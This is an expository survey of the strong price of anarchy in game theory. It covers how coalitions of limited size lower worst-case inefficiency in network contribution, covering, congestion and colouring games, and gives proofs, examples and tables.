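Network contribution games satisfy the condition no matter how the value of a friendship depends on effort. When a player redistributes their effort, only the values of their own friendships change, and the player receives half of each value. The player's payoff therefore changes by half as much as total welfare.

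The outcome in which players i to n have switched and the one in which only players i + 1 to n have switched differ only in player i's choice. Player i's payoff in the first therefore equals their payoff in the second plus half the difference in welfare. The second payoff is not negative, so the first is at least half that difference. When we add these inequalities over all players, the welfare terms for the intermediate outcomes cancel, so the payoffs sum to at least half of W(optimum) − W(s). This gives λ = μ = 1/2, so the strong price of anarchy is at most (3/2)/(1/2) = 3.

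If extra effort never lowers the value of a friendship, the bound improves to 2. Players who have not switched can then only help those who have, so the proof can ignore them and add players to the optimum one at a time. The sum is at least half of the optimal welfare, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 0. The bound is exact because the ratio in the line of four, which is 4/2.2 = 1.82, approaches 2 as the value of B–C falls towards 2.

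For Nash equilibria, the ratio is unbounded. Bachrach and colleagues show this with another line of four people, in which A–B and C–D are always worth 1 each and B–C is worth a large amount H if B and C both put all their effort into it. If both spend their effort elsewhere, neither gains by switching alone, so welfare stays at 2 although the optimum is H + 2. In this game, a coalition of two is enough to reach the optimum, because B and C can switch together.

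### When payoffs reflect contributions

The same cancellation works for a much broader class of games. Suppose that adding a player never lowers total welfare, and that each player receives at least a fraction γ of their marginal contribution, the amount by which welfare would fall if they left. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the game is then (γ, γ)-coalitionally smooth, so the strong price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/γ. If players receive their full marginal contribution, this bound is 2, while the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria can be as high as n.

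Adrian Vetta had already proved the bound of 2 for Nash equilibria in 2002, but he also assumed diminishing returns, meaning that a contribution is worth less when others have contributed more. This assumption fails when a project needs people with different skills, because a designer adds nothing until a programmer joins. Bachrach and colleagues study such projects in a game where participants share a project's value in proportion to their marginal contributions. If no project draws on more than g skills, and returns diminish within each skill, the strong price of anarchy is at most g + 1, but the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria is unbounded even with two skills.

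Coalitional smoothness gives only an upper bound, which can be far above the true ratio. In a game where three players must all act to gain anything, the first term of the sum is 1, because all three switch. If everyone abstains in s, the other two terms are 0, because player 1 does not switch and so blocks the others. The best possible λ is therefore 1/3, which gives a bound of 3. With n players the bound is n, but the true ratio is 1 for every n. The bound is loose because the proof sets aside a player who refuses to switch, and no player in this game would refuse.

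The method also requires all n players to move together in its first step, so it doesn't apply when only k of them can. Epstein and colleagues could divide the players into groups of k because players who share costs only help each other, but in some games players can also harm each other.

### Play that never settles

Many games have no strong equilibrium, so a bound on the worst one is vacuous for them. One response is to allow randomised plans that recommend an action to each player. The bound (1 + μ)/λ also holds for strong correlated equilibria, in which no coalition has a joint response to its recommendations that benefits every member, and for a version in which a coalition must choose its deviation before it receives any recommendations.

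But the prisoner's dilemma has neither kind of equilibrium, and even for games that have one, Bachrach and colleagues know of no learning procedure that leads to it. Looking for the least unstable plan instead can also be impractical. Liu and colleagues prove that one version of this problem is NP-hard to approximate, even if only one coalition can deviate and the number of joint actions is modest.

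Bachrach and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of stability and study a process that may go on forever. Each step has three parts:

1. Chance selects a coalition size k, with a probability proportional to 1/k.
2. Chance selects a coalition of that size, with all such coalitions equally likely.
3. The members choose the joint strategies that maximise their total payoff, given what everyone else is currently doing.

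In the long run, the optimal welfare is at most H(n)(1 + μ)/λ times the average welfare. The selected coalition earns at least as much in total as it would by switching to s*. This total includes the payoffs of all k members, but the removal argument includes only one member's payoff per coalition, so coalition sizes are selected with probability proportional to 1/k to correct for the difference. The weights 1, 1/2, …, 1/n add up to H(n), and dividing by this sum to turn them into probabilities adds the factor H(n) to the bound.

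The last line of the proof gives the slightly better bound (H(n) + μ)/λ. For network contribution games with 100 people, this bound is about 11.4, compared with 3 for strong equilibria. The process may take a long time to reach its long-run behaviour, but the average over any T steps satisfies the same bound multiplied by 2T/(T − 1), which is close to 2 when T is large.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays M each and mutual defection pays 1 each, shows how much this can help. The process selects a single player with probability 2/3 and the pair with probability 1/3. A single player defects, and the pair cooperates. In the long run, the players spend a third of the time both cooperating, a third with exactly one defecting and a third both defecting. The average total payoff is

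$$\frac{2M + (M+1) + 2}{3} = M + 1,$$

so the ratio is 2M/(M + 1). This is less than 2 for every M, although the only Nash equilibrium has a ratio of M. The general bound is 3, since the game is (1/2, 0)-coalitionally smooth and H(2) = 3/2.

The result assumes that players can pay each other. If one player is defecting when the pair meets, switching to mutual cooperation lowers that player's payoff from M + 1 to M. The defector would agree only if the other player paid compensation, which the definition of a k-strong equilibrium rules out.

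### Small coalitions with one objective

Limits on coalition size are easier to handle when the players share an objective. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) considers agents, such as the robots in a fleet, that an engineer has designed to maximise the same welfare W. A coalition then moves exactly when the move raises W, so a proof does not need to find a member who would refuse.

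In a k-strong equilibrium s, no coalition of k agents can raise W by switching to its part of the optimum s*. This holds for every such coalition, so it also holds on average:

$$W(s) \ge \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|C|=k} W(s^*_C, s_{-C}).$$

Suppose the average on the right is at least λW(s*) − μW(s) for every outcome s. Then (1 + μ)W(s) ≥ λW(s*), and the k-strong price of anarchy is again at most (1 + μ)/λ. This condition is a counterpart of coalitional smoothness for coalitions of size k. Because most agents stay where they are and preserve much of the current welfare, μ can be negative, though it must be above −1. A similar count over coalitions of k players works for the colouring games of Apt and colleagues, where payoffs are individual.

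A covering problem shows what the averaging achieves. Each agent chooses a set of sites to watch from a list of permitted sets, and a site's value counts once if at least one agent watches it. Let E be the total value of the sites that agents watch only in the equilibrium, O the value of those they watch only in the optimum, and B the value of those they watch in both. Now let a random coalition of k agents switch to the optimum:

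- Each site in O gains a watcher with probability at least k/n.
- Each site in E loses all its watchers with probability at most k/n.
- A site in B is lost only if its present watchers all leave and none of its watchers in the optimum are in the coalition. The probability of this is at most (k/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1).

Since the average coalition cannot raise W, the expected gain is no more than the expected loss. Dividing by k/n gives

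$$O \le E + \frac{n-k}{n-1}\,B.$$

The optimal welfare is O + B and the equilibrium welfare is E + B, so

$$k\text{-strong price of anarchy} \le 1 + \frac{n-k}{n-1} = 2 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

In terms of the general condition, λ is k/n and 1 + μ is k/n times this bound.

### A game that reaches the bound

An example with four agents shows that the covering bound is exact for k = 2. Each ordered pair of agents has a site of value 1, which makes 12 such sites. The first agent of the pair watches the site in the equilibrium, and the second watches it in the optimum. Each agent also has a private site of value 2, which it watches only in the optimum. Each agent can choose only between its equilibrium sites and its optimum sites.

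The equilibrium has a welfare of 12, and the optimum has a welfare of 12 + 8 = 20. The effect of a switch depends only on how many agents take part:

| Agents who switch | Value lost | Value gained | Change in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | +8 |

No single agent or pair can raise W, so the outcome is a 2-strong equilibrium. Its ratio is 20/12 = 5/3 = 2 − 1/3. The same construction with private sites of value n − k also reaches the bound for other values of n and k.

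Such worst cases are fragile, since W does not change when a pair switches. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves a similar result for individual players. If a congestion game attains the highest possible price of anarchy for its class, every player in the worst equilibrium is indifferent between their current action and their action in the optimum. The paper also bounds the price of anarchy for equilibria in which players prefer their current actions by some margin.

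However, a small margin may barely change the ratio. If the private sites in the four-agent game are worth 1.9 instead of 2, every agent or pair that switches strictly lowers W, but the ratio only falls from 1.67 to 1.63.

### Finding the exact bound with a linear program

In other games, the best λ and μ are harder to find by hand. Ferguson and colleagues show how to compute the exact bound for resource allocation games, in which the value of each resource depends on how many agents use it. They turn the search for the worst possible game into a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems efficiently. The reduction has four steps:

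1. Keep only two actions for each agent, the one in the worst equilibrium and the one in the optimum. Removing the others cannot make the equilibrium unstable, so the ratio stays the same.
2. Label each resource with three numbers, which count the agents who use it only in the equilibrium, only in the optimum, and in both. Resources with the same label have the same effect on the averages, so a game reduces to the total value of the resources with each label.
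3. For each coalition size up to k, replace the separate equilibrium conditions with their sum.
4. Fix the equilibrium welfare at 1 and maximise the optimal welfare.

With 20 agents, the program has 1,770 unknowns, one for each label. For k = 10, the third step replaces the conditions for 616,665 coalitions with ten inequalities.

Ferguson and colleagues show that the bound is tight for every n and k, even though it comes from adding up conditions, which normally loses information because one coalition's loss can hide another's gain. They build a game from the program's solution by arranging the resources in rings and repeating each ring for every order of the agents. All coalitions of the same size are then in the same position, so if the average coalition does not gain, none does.

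### The price of larger groups

Ferguson and colleagues plot the result for covering problems with 20 agents, and the formula gives the exact values. The table also shows how many alternative outcomes are within reach of coalitions of at most k agents, if each agent has three actions:

| Largest coalition k | Worst-case ratio | Alternatives within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 800 |
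| 5 | 1.79 | 583,568 |
| 10 | 1.53 | about 320 million |
| 20 | 1 | about 3.5 billion |

Each additional member lowers the worst-case ratio by the same amount, 1/19, but the number of alternatives grows much faster. With many agents and a fixed k, coalitions barely lower the ratio. For a thousand agents, pairs lower it only from 2 to 1.999. The ratio is already constant for k = 1, so there is no larger coalition size at which it first becomes constant, and a real improvement requires coalitions that contain a substantial fraction of the agents.

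The agents eventually reach a k-strong equilibrium. Each revision raises W, so play can never return to an earlier outcome. If every coalition of up to k agents gets a turn in each round, play stops after at most as many rounds as there are outcomes. If the next coalition to move is chosen at random, play still stops with probability 1. The bound on the number of rounds is weak, since 20 agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion outcomes. Ferguson and colleagues leave the costs of communication and computation to future work.

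### Giving agents a different objective

Giving agents an objective that differs from the true welfare can be an easier way to improve efficiency. Suppose two agents maximize the true welfare, and each watches one site of value 1. Each could instead watch the other's site and a private site, also of value 1. If only one agent switches, welfare doesn't change, because the agent adds its private site but leaves its old site unwatched. Neither agent therefore has a reason to switch alone, and welfare stays at 2, although it would be 4 if both switched.

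Suppose the engineer rewards a second watcher at a site with 0.4 times the site's value, even though a second watcher adds no real value. The first agent to switch now gains 0.4 because it joins the other agent's site. The second agent then gains even more by switching too, which moves them from the bad equilibrium to the optimum.

For k = 1, where each agent decides alone, Martin Gairing had found the best rule of this kind. With 20 agents, redesigning the objective this way lowers the worst-case ratio from 2 to about 1.58. To do as well with the original objective, the agents would need coalitions of up to nine, almost half of the group.

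Combining coalitions with redesigned objectives can improve efficiency further. A second linear program limits how well any redesigned objective can perform for each k. The program allows coalitions of different sizes to use different objectives. Ferguson and colleagues conjecture that a single objective for all sizes can reach this limit, but they did not prove it. When k = n, no redesign is needed because all the agents together choose the optimum.

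### What a shared objective assumes away

A shared objective removes two of the main difficulties with coalitions. First, a k-strong equilibrium exists for every k, because no coalition can improve on the optimum, whereas general games may have none. Second, the price of anarchy always falls to 1 when k = n, because the players' interests cannot conflict.

Neither holds when agents have their own payoffs. A coalition can then leave an optimum and harm everyone else, and its members' choices may also conflict with each other. In Max-k-Cut games, where each player wants a different colour from their neighbours, *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* shows that a move can benefit every member and still leave many pairs of neighbouring members with the same colour. The number of these conflicts can grow with the square of the coalition's size, but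 it is at most the number of members if they have no more than five neighbours within the coalition on average.

The results therefore apply better to robots, sensors and servers with a single owner than to competing firms or drivers. Agents with a single owner are not selfish, so the k-strong price of anarchy measures the efficiency lost by making decisions locally.

### Altruism in congestion games

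In congestion games where delays rise linearly, altruistic agents, who minimise the total delay, do worse than selfish ones in the worst case. For k = 1, the price of anarchy is 3 for altruistic agents and 2.5 for selfish ones, and even the best-designed objective lowers it only to about 2.012. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* applies the averaging method and linear programs to find how much coalitions of altruists lower the price of anarchy.

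A game with three agents shows how altruism can make things worse. Each agent has a large resource, where every user pays four times the number of users. For every ordered pair of agents there is also a small resource, where every user pays the number of users. Each agent has two options:

- Use the large resources of the other two agents, and the small resources for which it comes first in the pair.
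- Use its own large resource, and the small resources for which it comes second in the pair.

If everyone chooses the first option, the total cost is 54. If everyone chooses the second, it is 18. An agent who switches alone to the second option lowers its own cost from 18 to 16, so a selfish agent would switch. But this raises the others' costs by 2 in total, so the total cost does not change and an altruist stays. Everyone choosing the first option is therefore an equilibrium for altruists, with a ratio of 3. Because an altruist counts the harm to agents who have not yet switched, it may not switch first, even when everyone would be better off if all switched. Two altruists who switch together lower the total cost from 54 to 42, so this is no longer an equilibrium when pairs can coordinate.

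The paper plots the ratio for larger k without giving a formula, but the linear case can be solved by hand. Let r = (k − 1)/(n − 1), and consider a resource with A users in the equilibrium and B different users in the optimum. If its delay equals its number of users, its total cost in the equilibrium is A². When a random coalition of k agents switches to the optimum, the average reduction in this cost is k/n times

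$$2A(A-B) - (1-r)(A+B) - r(A-B)^2.$$

Over all resources, these reductions add up to at most 0, because the outcome is an equilibrium. For whole numbers A and B, the expression is always at least A² − (3 − 2r)B². The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 3 − 2r times the optimal cost. Agents who use the resource in both outcomes, or delays with a constant part, don't weaken the bound. For three or more agents, the program for the lower bound gives the same value, so

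$$k\text{-strong price of anarchy} = 3 - 2\,\frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

With 21 agents, the values are:

| Largest coalition k | Worst-case ratio for altruists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 2 |
| 21 | 1 |

Altruistic agents have a worse guarantee than selfish agents when everyone acts alone. They match the guarantee for selfish individuals when coalitions contain about a quarter of the agents, and match the guarantee for the best-designed individual objective at about half. Coalitions don't improve the worst-case ratio for selfish agents, which stays at 5/2 for every k when the number of players is unlimited, as the earlier game with rows of players shows. Altruists therefore have a much better guarantee than selfish agents when large groups can coordinate.

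The paper also plots results for delays that grow faster than linearly. In all four classes it plots, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and the ratio falls as k grows.

### Groups with fixed membership

A k-strong equilibrium has to withstand every coalition of up to k agents, so each agent may need to coordinate with all the others at different times. With 20 agents and k = 2, there are 190 possible pairs. Dividing the agents into ten fixed pairs would require far less communication but could separate a pair that needs to coordinate. In the line of four friends, if A is grouped with B and C with D, then B and C can't agree on their valuable joint project. Ferguson and colleagues therefore use overlapping groups, so that an agent who belongs to several groups connects decisions in different parts of the system.

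Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, find a case in which fixed groups work better than unrestricted communication. Each of n self-interested players chooses one of m identical resources, such as servers. A player's cost rises with the number of players on the same resource, and each additional user adds at least as much as the one before. Players can talk only within their own group, and their agreements are not binding. A group reaches an agreement if it meets three conditions:

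- *Envy-freeness.* All members have the same expected cost.
- *Credibility.* No member gains by breaking the agreement alone.
- *Pareto optimality.* No other agreement is better for some members and worse for none.

With three players and two servers, the best outcome puts two players on one server and one on the other. If all three can talk, they may never agree, because everybody wants to be the one who is alone. If nobody can talk, each may as well choose at random, and all three end up on the same server a quarter of the time. If only players 1 and 2 can talk, they agree to use different servers. Player 3 then joins one of them, and the outcome is always optimal. If each player's cost is the number of players on their server, the total cost of this outcome is 5, compared with an average of 6 for random choices.

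Lee and colleagues prove that the outcome has the lowest possible total cost if the size of every group is a multiple of m, the number of servers, except for at most one group with fewer than m players. For example, with seven players and three servers, groups of 3, 3 and 1 always produce the best split, which is 3, 2 and 2 players per server. Groups of 3, 2 and 2 may not, because the two smaller groups cannot coordinate and may both choose the same two servers. A group of four could not reach an agreement, because four players cannot split equally across three servers.

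The result addresses a different problem from the k-strong price of anarchy. In any pure Nash equilibrium of this game, the numbers of players on two servers differ by at most one, because otherwise someone would move. Every pure equilibrium is therefore optimal, and the price of anarchy is 1 even without communication. The groups prevent the loss that occurs when players choose at random because they don't know which equilibrium the others expect.

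The proof also makes the strong assumption that players consider all resources equally likely to be crowded by the other groups. This is reasonable when the resources are identical, or when players know the range of possible costs but not which resource has which cost. If one of two servers is known to be 10 per cent more expensive, two players who talk may again fail to agree, because the one on the expensive server envies the other. Players who cannot talk then no longer have a clear reason to expect any particular behaviour from each other.

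## Coordinating with neighbours: pairs make the bound finite (2015 to 2023)

People who choose a mobile phone provider often want the one their friends use. The colouring games of Apt and colleagues model such choices. Colours stand for providers, and each player has their own list of colours because not every provider is open to everyone. A player earns 1 for each neighbour with the same colour, so each pair of matching neighbours adds 2 to the total welfare. The players have individual payoffs, unlike the agents in a robot fleet, but each payoff is a sum over pairs of neighbours. This makes coalitions of limited size much easier to analyse.

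### Private colours and a common colour

Suppose each player can choose a private colour, which nobody else has, or a common colour, which everybody has. If all players choose their private colours, nobody matches and the welfare is 0. A player who switches to the common colour alone still matches nobody, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone chose the common colour, every link would match, and the welfare would be twice the number of links. The ratio is therefore infinite on every graph with at least one link.

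Two neighbours who switch together earn 1 each, so the outcome is not 2-strong. In a connected network, the remaining players then switch one at a time, without further coalitions, until they reach the optimum, because anyone with a neighbour on the common colour earns at least 1 by joining and 0 by staying.

In the bad equilibrium, only neighbours need different colours, as Kleer and Schäfer (2020) point out in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*. On a square grid, two alternating colours and a common one are enough. If a game has too few colours to give all neighbours different ones, at least one link always matches, and the ratio on that graph is finite even for k = 1.

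### How the ratio falls with coalition size

For k from 2 to n, the bounds of Apt and colleagues are

$$2\,\frac{n-1}{k-1} - 1 \;\le\; k\text{-strong price of anarchy} \;\le\; 2\,\frac{n-1}{k-1},$$

and the ratio is exactly 2 when k = n. For 101 players, this gives:

| Largest coalition k | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | unbounded |
| 2 | 199 to 200 |
| 11 | 19 to 20 |
| 101 | 2 |

The price of anarchy becomes finite when pairs of players can coordinate, but it is still almost twice the number of players, n. A constant bound requires the maximum coalition size, k, to grow in proportion to n.

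The lower bound comes from a network with k hubs. Every hub is linked to every other player, and the remaining n − k players are linked only to the hubs. The hubs can choose blue or a common colour, and the others can choose red or the common colour. Suppose there are 101 players and k = 11. If all the hubs choose blue and all the others choose red, each hub earns 10 and the others earn nothing, for a total of 110. If everyone chose the common colour, the total would be 2,090, or 19 times as much.

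A hub that switches as part of a coalition of eleven matches at most ten others, so it gains nothing. A coalition without hubs gains nothing either, because its members have no links to each other. The outcome is therefore 11-strong. It is not 12-strong, because if all eleven hubs and one other player switch, each of the twelve matches eleven others and gains.

A line of four players, A–B–C–D, shows why a ratio of 2 can remain even when all players can switch together. A can choose only red and D only green, while B can choose red or blue and C can choose blue or green. If B and C both choose blue, they earn 1 each and the welfare is 2. If B matched A and C matched D, the welfare would be 4, but B and C would still earn 1 each. They therefore have no reason to switch, and the outcome is a strong equilibrium.

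### Counting players and pairs

Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, prove the same upper bound for a much larger class of games. Each linked pair plays its own two-player game, in which both receive the same payoff, which depends on their two choices and is never negative. The payoff can be higher when their choices match or when they differ, as when two competing firms profit from entering different markets. Players can also have individual preferences, which give them extra payoffs for certain options whatever the others do.

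Let W(s) be the welfare of a k-strong equilibrium s, and W(s\*) the welfare of the optimum s\*. Without individual preferences, the proof has two steps:

1. Take any coalition of k players and apply the removal argument to it. Each time a player drops out, that player's present payoff is at least what they would earn in the optimum from the members still in the coalition. The proof can ignore payoffs from everyone else because they are never negative. Each pair inside the coalition counts exactly once, when the first of the two drops out. The members' present payoffs therefore add up to at least the sum of one player's optimal payoff from each pair in the coalition.
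2. Add up these inequalities over all coalitions of size k. Each player belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of them, and each pair belongs to $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$. In the optimum, both players in a pair receive its payoff, but step 1 counts only one of them. Therefore,

$$\binom{n-1}{k-1} W(s) \ge \frac{1}{2}\binom{n-2}{k-2} W(s^*).$$

Rearranging gives a ratio of at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1). For example, with five players and k = 3, there are ten coalitions of three. Each player is in six of them and each pair is in three, so 6W(s) ≥ (3/2)W(s\*) and the ratio is at most 4.

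The factor of 2 comes from counting only one player's payoff from each pair. The other factor reflects the limit on coalition size, because a random coalition that contains a given player also contains a given neighbour with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1). For k = 1, no coalition contains a pair, so the proof gives no bound.

Individual preferences don't weaken the bound, because a player can act on them without anyone's help. In 2021, Aloisio, Flammini and colleagues showed in *Distance Polymatrix Coordination Games* that these preferences make the bound exact. In their example, one hub has a link to each of the other n − 1 players. A link gives both of its players a utility of 1 if both adopt a new standard and 0 otherwise. The hub also has an individual preference that gives it k − 1 if it chooses the old standard.

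If everyone keeps the old standard, the welfare is k − 1. If the hub and k − 1 others switched together, the hub would still earn k − 1, so it has no reason to join. The others gain nothing by switching without the hub. If everyone switched, the welfare would be 2(n − 1), so the ratio is exactly 2(n − 1)/(k − 1).

### Networks where everyone has few neighbours

Counting over all coalitions gives a poor bound when players have few neighbours, because most coalitions contain hardly any linked pairs. Kleer and Schäfer consider only pairs of neighbours and get a bound that doesn't depend on n. Their argument is short when all links have equal value.

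In a 2-strong equilibrium, at least one end of every link that matches in the optimum must earn 1 or more, because otherwise both ends could switch to their optimal colour together and gain. The proof assigns the link to that player. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, no player is assigned more than Δ links, so the number of links that match in the optimum is at most Δ times the equilibrium welfare. Each of these links adds 2 to the optimal welfare, so the ratio is at most 2Δ for every k ≥ 2.

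On a square grid, where nobody has more than four neighbours, the ratio for pairs is therefore at most 8, regardless of the number of players. In any network with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours, pairs are enough to bound the ratio by a constant.

Larger coalitions may add little in such networks. Aloisio and colleagues use networks in which every player has exactly Δ neighbours and every cycle has more than k players. Each link again gives 1 to both players if both adopt a new standard, and every player gets 1 from keeping the old one. A coalition of at most k players is too small to contain a cycle, so some member has at most one neighbour in it. That member would get at most 1 by switching, which is no more than the old standard gives.

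The outcome in which everyone keeps the old standard is therefore a k-strong equilibrium, with a ratio of Δ. The upper bound of 2Δ also extends to general pairwise payoffs with individual preferences. Together, these bounds place the worst case in this wider class between Δ and 2Δ for every fixed k of at least 2.

A few players with many neighbours are enough to raise the bound. Kleer and Schäfer study networks in which each possible link exists with the same probability. If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as n grows, the best-connected player has on the order of ln n/ln ln n neighbours. When links can differ in value, the worst-case ratio for any fixed k ≥ 2 grows at the same rate. If the link probability stays fixed instead, the number of neighbours and the ratio both grow in proportion to n.

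The worst case in the sparser networks depends on carefully chosen link values and colour lists. The ratio is constant if all links have equal value and the lists are random, provided that any two players have a colour in common with at least some fixed probability. Many separate pairs of neighbours then have a common colour, and at least one player in each pair must earn something. The welfare of any 2-strong equilibrium therefore grows in proportion to n, as does the number of links.

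### Players who want a large gain

A customer might not switch provider for a slightly better deal. Rahn and Schäfer allow for this with a factor α of at least 1. A coalition moves only if every member's payoff would rise by more than a factor of α, so with α = 1.1 each member must gain more than 10 per cent. An outcome is an α-approximate k-strong equilibrium if no coalition of up to k players would leave it under this rule.

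In the proof, a player who drops out may now be giving up a gain of up to a factor of α. Each inequality weakens by this factor, and so does the final bound:

$$2\alpha\,\frac{n-1}{k-1} + 1 - 2\alpha \;\le\; \text{worst-case ratio} \;\le\; 2\alpha\,\frac{n-1}{k-1}.$$

With 101 players, k = 11 and α = 2, the ratio is between 37 and 40. For k = n, it is exactly 2α. In the line of four, suppose a match between A and B, or between C and D, gives each player α, while a match between B and C still gives each 1. B and C could each raise their payoff from 1 to α by switching, but they stay matched because the gain is not more than a factor of α. Welfare is then 2 instead of 4α.

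A larger α gives a weaker bound that applies to more games. Some of these games have no k-strong equilibrium, so the bound for α = 1 does not apply to them. They all have a 2-approximate k-strong equilibrium for every k, so the bound of 4(n − 1)/(k − 1) for α = 2 covers the whole class.

### Fixing some players' choices

Rahn and Schäfer also look for ways to improve Nash equilibria without coalitions. Dividing each pair's payoff unequally doesn't help in general. In the private-colour example, a player who switches alone creates no match, so there is no payoff to divide.

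Fixing the choices of k players is more effective. A planner picks the k players with the highest payoffs in the optimum and makes them play their strategies from it, while the others choose freely. The ratio is then at most n/k in any resulting Nash equilibrium.

The proof puts a lower bound on what each player earns from the fixed players. A free player can choose their part of the optimum, and so earn at least as much from the fixed players as they would in the optimum. The fixed players also earn at least as much from each other as they would in the optimum. Both players in a pair receive the same amount, so the equilibrium welfare is at least the total that the fixed players would earn in the optimum. Since the fixed players are the k highest earners there, this total is at least k/n of the optimal welfare.

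With 101 players, fixing even one gives a finite bound of 101 on the ratio. Fixing two lowers the bound to 50.5, and fixing eleven lowers it to about 9.2. The bounds for two and eleven are less than half the worst-case ratios when coalitions of the same size can form. In the private-colour example on a connected network, fixing one player on the common colour is enough to make everyone else switch to it.

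This method can still leave a large loss. Suppose five players all have links to each other and can choose red or blue. The planner fixes two on red, but the other three choose blue. Each blue player matches two others and would also match two after switching to red, so nobody moves. The welfare is 8 instead of 20, a ratio of 5/2. If pairs could move, two blue players would gain by switching together, because each would then match three others.

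In the colouring game, the planner can release the fixed players once the others have settled. Any player who then gains by switching raises total welfare by twice that gain, so welfare cannot fall below the guaranteed level.

Unlike coalitions, this method requires someone who knows a good outcome and can impose part of it. Finding the smallest group that guarantees a given welfare is NP-hard. If pairs earn something only when they make the same choice, a known approximation method finds an outcome with at least half the optimal welfare. Using that outcome instead of the optimum gives a bound of 2n/k when k of the n players are fixed, or about 18 for eleven players out of 101.

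On some networks, players can reach a strong equilibrium without forming coalitions if they move in a suitable order. Rahn and Schäfer prove that this always happens in a colouring game on a tree when players choose one after another, starting from the root and anticipating later choices. The ratio is therefore at most 2.

### When everyone has the same options

In *A Unified Framework for Strong Price of Anarchy in Clustering Games* (2015), Feldman and Friedler analysed games in which some links reward players for matching and others reward them for differing. Two nearby radio stations, for example, want different frequencies. The analysis covers both games in which players have separate lists of options and games in which they all have the same list.

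The private-colour example depends on players having different lists of colours. If everybody has the same c colours and all links reward matching, some colour is used by at least 1/c of a player's neighbours, so in a Nash equilibrium every player earns at least 1/c of the most they could ever get. The price of anarchy is therefore at most c, even without coalitions. With equal splitting on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, Kleer and Schäfer show that it is at most 7, however many colours there are.

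For 101 players, the bounds of Feldman and Friedler give the following worst-case ratios:

| Options | What links reward | k = 1 | k = 11 | k = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | matching, or a mixture | unbounded | at most 20 | 2 |
| The same ten | matching | 10 | at most 7.1 | 1.9 |
| The same ten | a mixture | 10 | at most 7.1 | at most 1.99 |
| The same two | differing, or a mixture | 2 | at most 1.95 | 1.5 |

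The better bounds for identical lists come from renaming the colours. Swapping red and blue throughout an optimal outcome gives another optimum. A k-strong equilibrium must withstand moves towards each of these optima, and Feldman and Friedler combine the resulting inequalities.

For strong equilibria with c colours and links that reward matching, the ratio is exactly 2 − 1/c. A line of 2c players reaches this ratio when the first two players choose one colour, the next two another, and so on, so that only c of the 2c − 1 links match. The two players at the ends already earn the most they can. The others earn 1 and would gain only by matching both neighbours. A group switching to a new colour would therefore need players with that colour on both sides, but each colour appears in only one place, so no group can gain by switching.

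With two colours and links that reward players for choosing different colours, the ratio is at most 2 − (k − 1)/(2(n − 1)). Feldman and Friedler prove that the worst case remains 2 even if k grows as fast as $n^{0.99}$, so improving the ratio requires coalitions that contain almost a fixed fraction of the players.

With three colours and links that reward players for choosing different ones, the exact strong price of anarchy is less clear. Gourvès and Monnot published a value of 1.25, but Feldman and Friedler report an error in the proof of the upper bound. The corrected argument shows only that the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.375.

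The number of colours also affects the best equilibrium. If there are only two, every optimum is a strong equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 for every k. With three or more colours, an optimum may not be a strong equilibrium, as the counterexamples in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* show.

### Benefits from other people's links

People can also benefit from relationships they are not part of. A researcher may gain when close colleagues work well together, for example. Aloisio and colleagues model this by giving each player a share of the payoffs from links further away, up to a chosen distance. The share is β for a link that starts at one of the player's neighbours, and no larger than β for links beyond that. For k ≥ 2, the worst-case ratio is exactly

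$$\frac{\big(2 + \beta(n-2)\big)(n-1)}{k-1}.$$

The proof uses the same removal and counting steps. The only change is that a link can now benefit all n players instead of two, so the factor of 2 becomes 2 + β(n − 2).

The earlier example with one hub reaches this bound too. When everyone adopts the new standard, each outer player earns 1 from their own link and β from each of the other n − 2 links. The hub still earns only n − 1, so the coalition needed to make it switch is no smaller than before, even though the outer players now have far more to gain.

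With 101 players and β = 1/2, the ratio is 5,150 for k = 2, 515 for k = 11 and 51.5 for k = 101. When β = 0, the ratio for k = 101 is 2. If β is above 0 and does not shrink as n grows, no coalition size gives a constant bound, because the hub ignores most of the benefit that its choice brings to others.

If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, letting pairs coordinate again makes the ratio constant for a fixed distance. With Δ = 4, β = 1/2 and benefits from links up to one step away, Aloisio and colleagues' bounds give a worst-case ratio between 4 and 20. The upper bound grows exponentially with the distance, and the lower bound does too if the shares do not fall towards zero.

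On general networks, even the best k-strong equilibrium can be almost as bad as the worst. With β = 0, 101 players and k = 11, Aloisio and colleagues' construction gives a price of stability of about 18, compared with a price of anarchy of 20. The construction includes a small conflict between two central players that makes every good outcome unstable. The two can gain by switching together from one option to another, but then one gains by switching back, and the other follows. These moves barely affect total welfare, but they repeat endlessly, so only a bad outcome is stable.

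In 2023, Aloisio extended the model to groups of more than two players who earn a payoff together. Aloisio, Flammini and Vinci (2024) studied exact and approximate strong equilibria in such games in *Generalized Distance Polymatrix Games*. The earlier game in which three players must all act shows that pairs are no longer enough to make the ratio finite.

The counting proof shows what larger coalitions can achieve. Suppose every payoff comes from a group of m players, all of whom receive the same amount, and nobody benefits from groups they don't belong to. A coalition of at least m players can contain a whole group, so the ratio is finite for k ≥ m. For groups of three, counting how often each player and each group appears gives a bound of

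$$3\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{(k-1)(k-2)}.$$

With 101 players, this is 14,850 for k = 3, 330 for k = 11 and 3 for k = 101.

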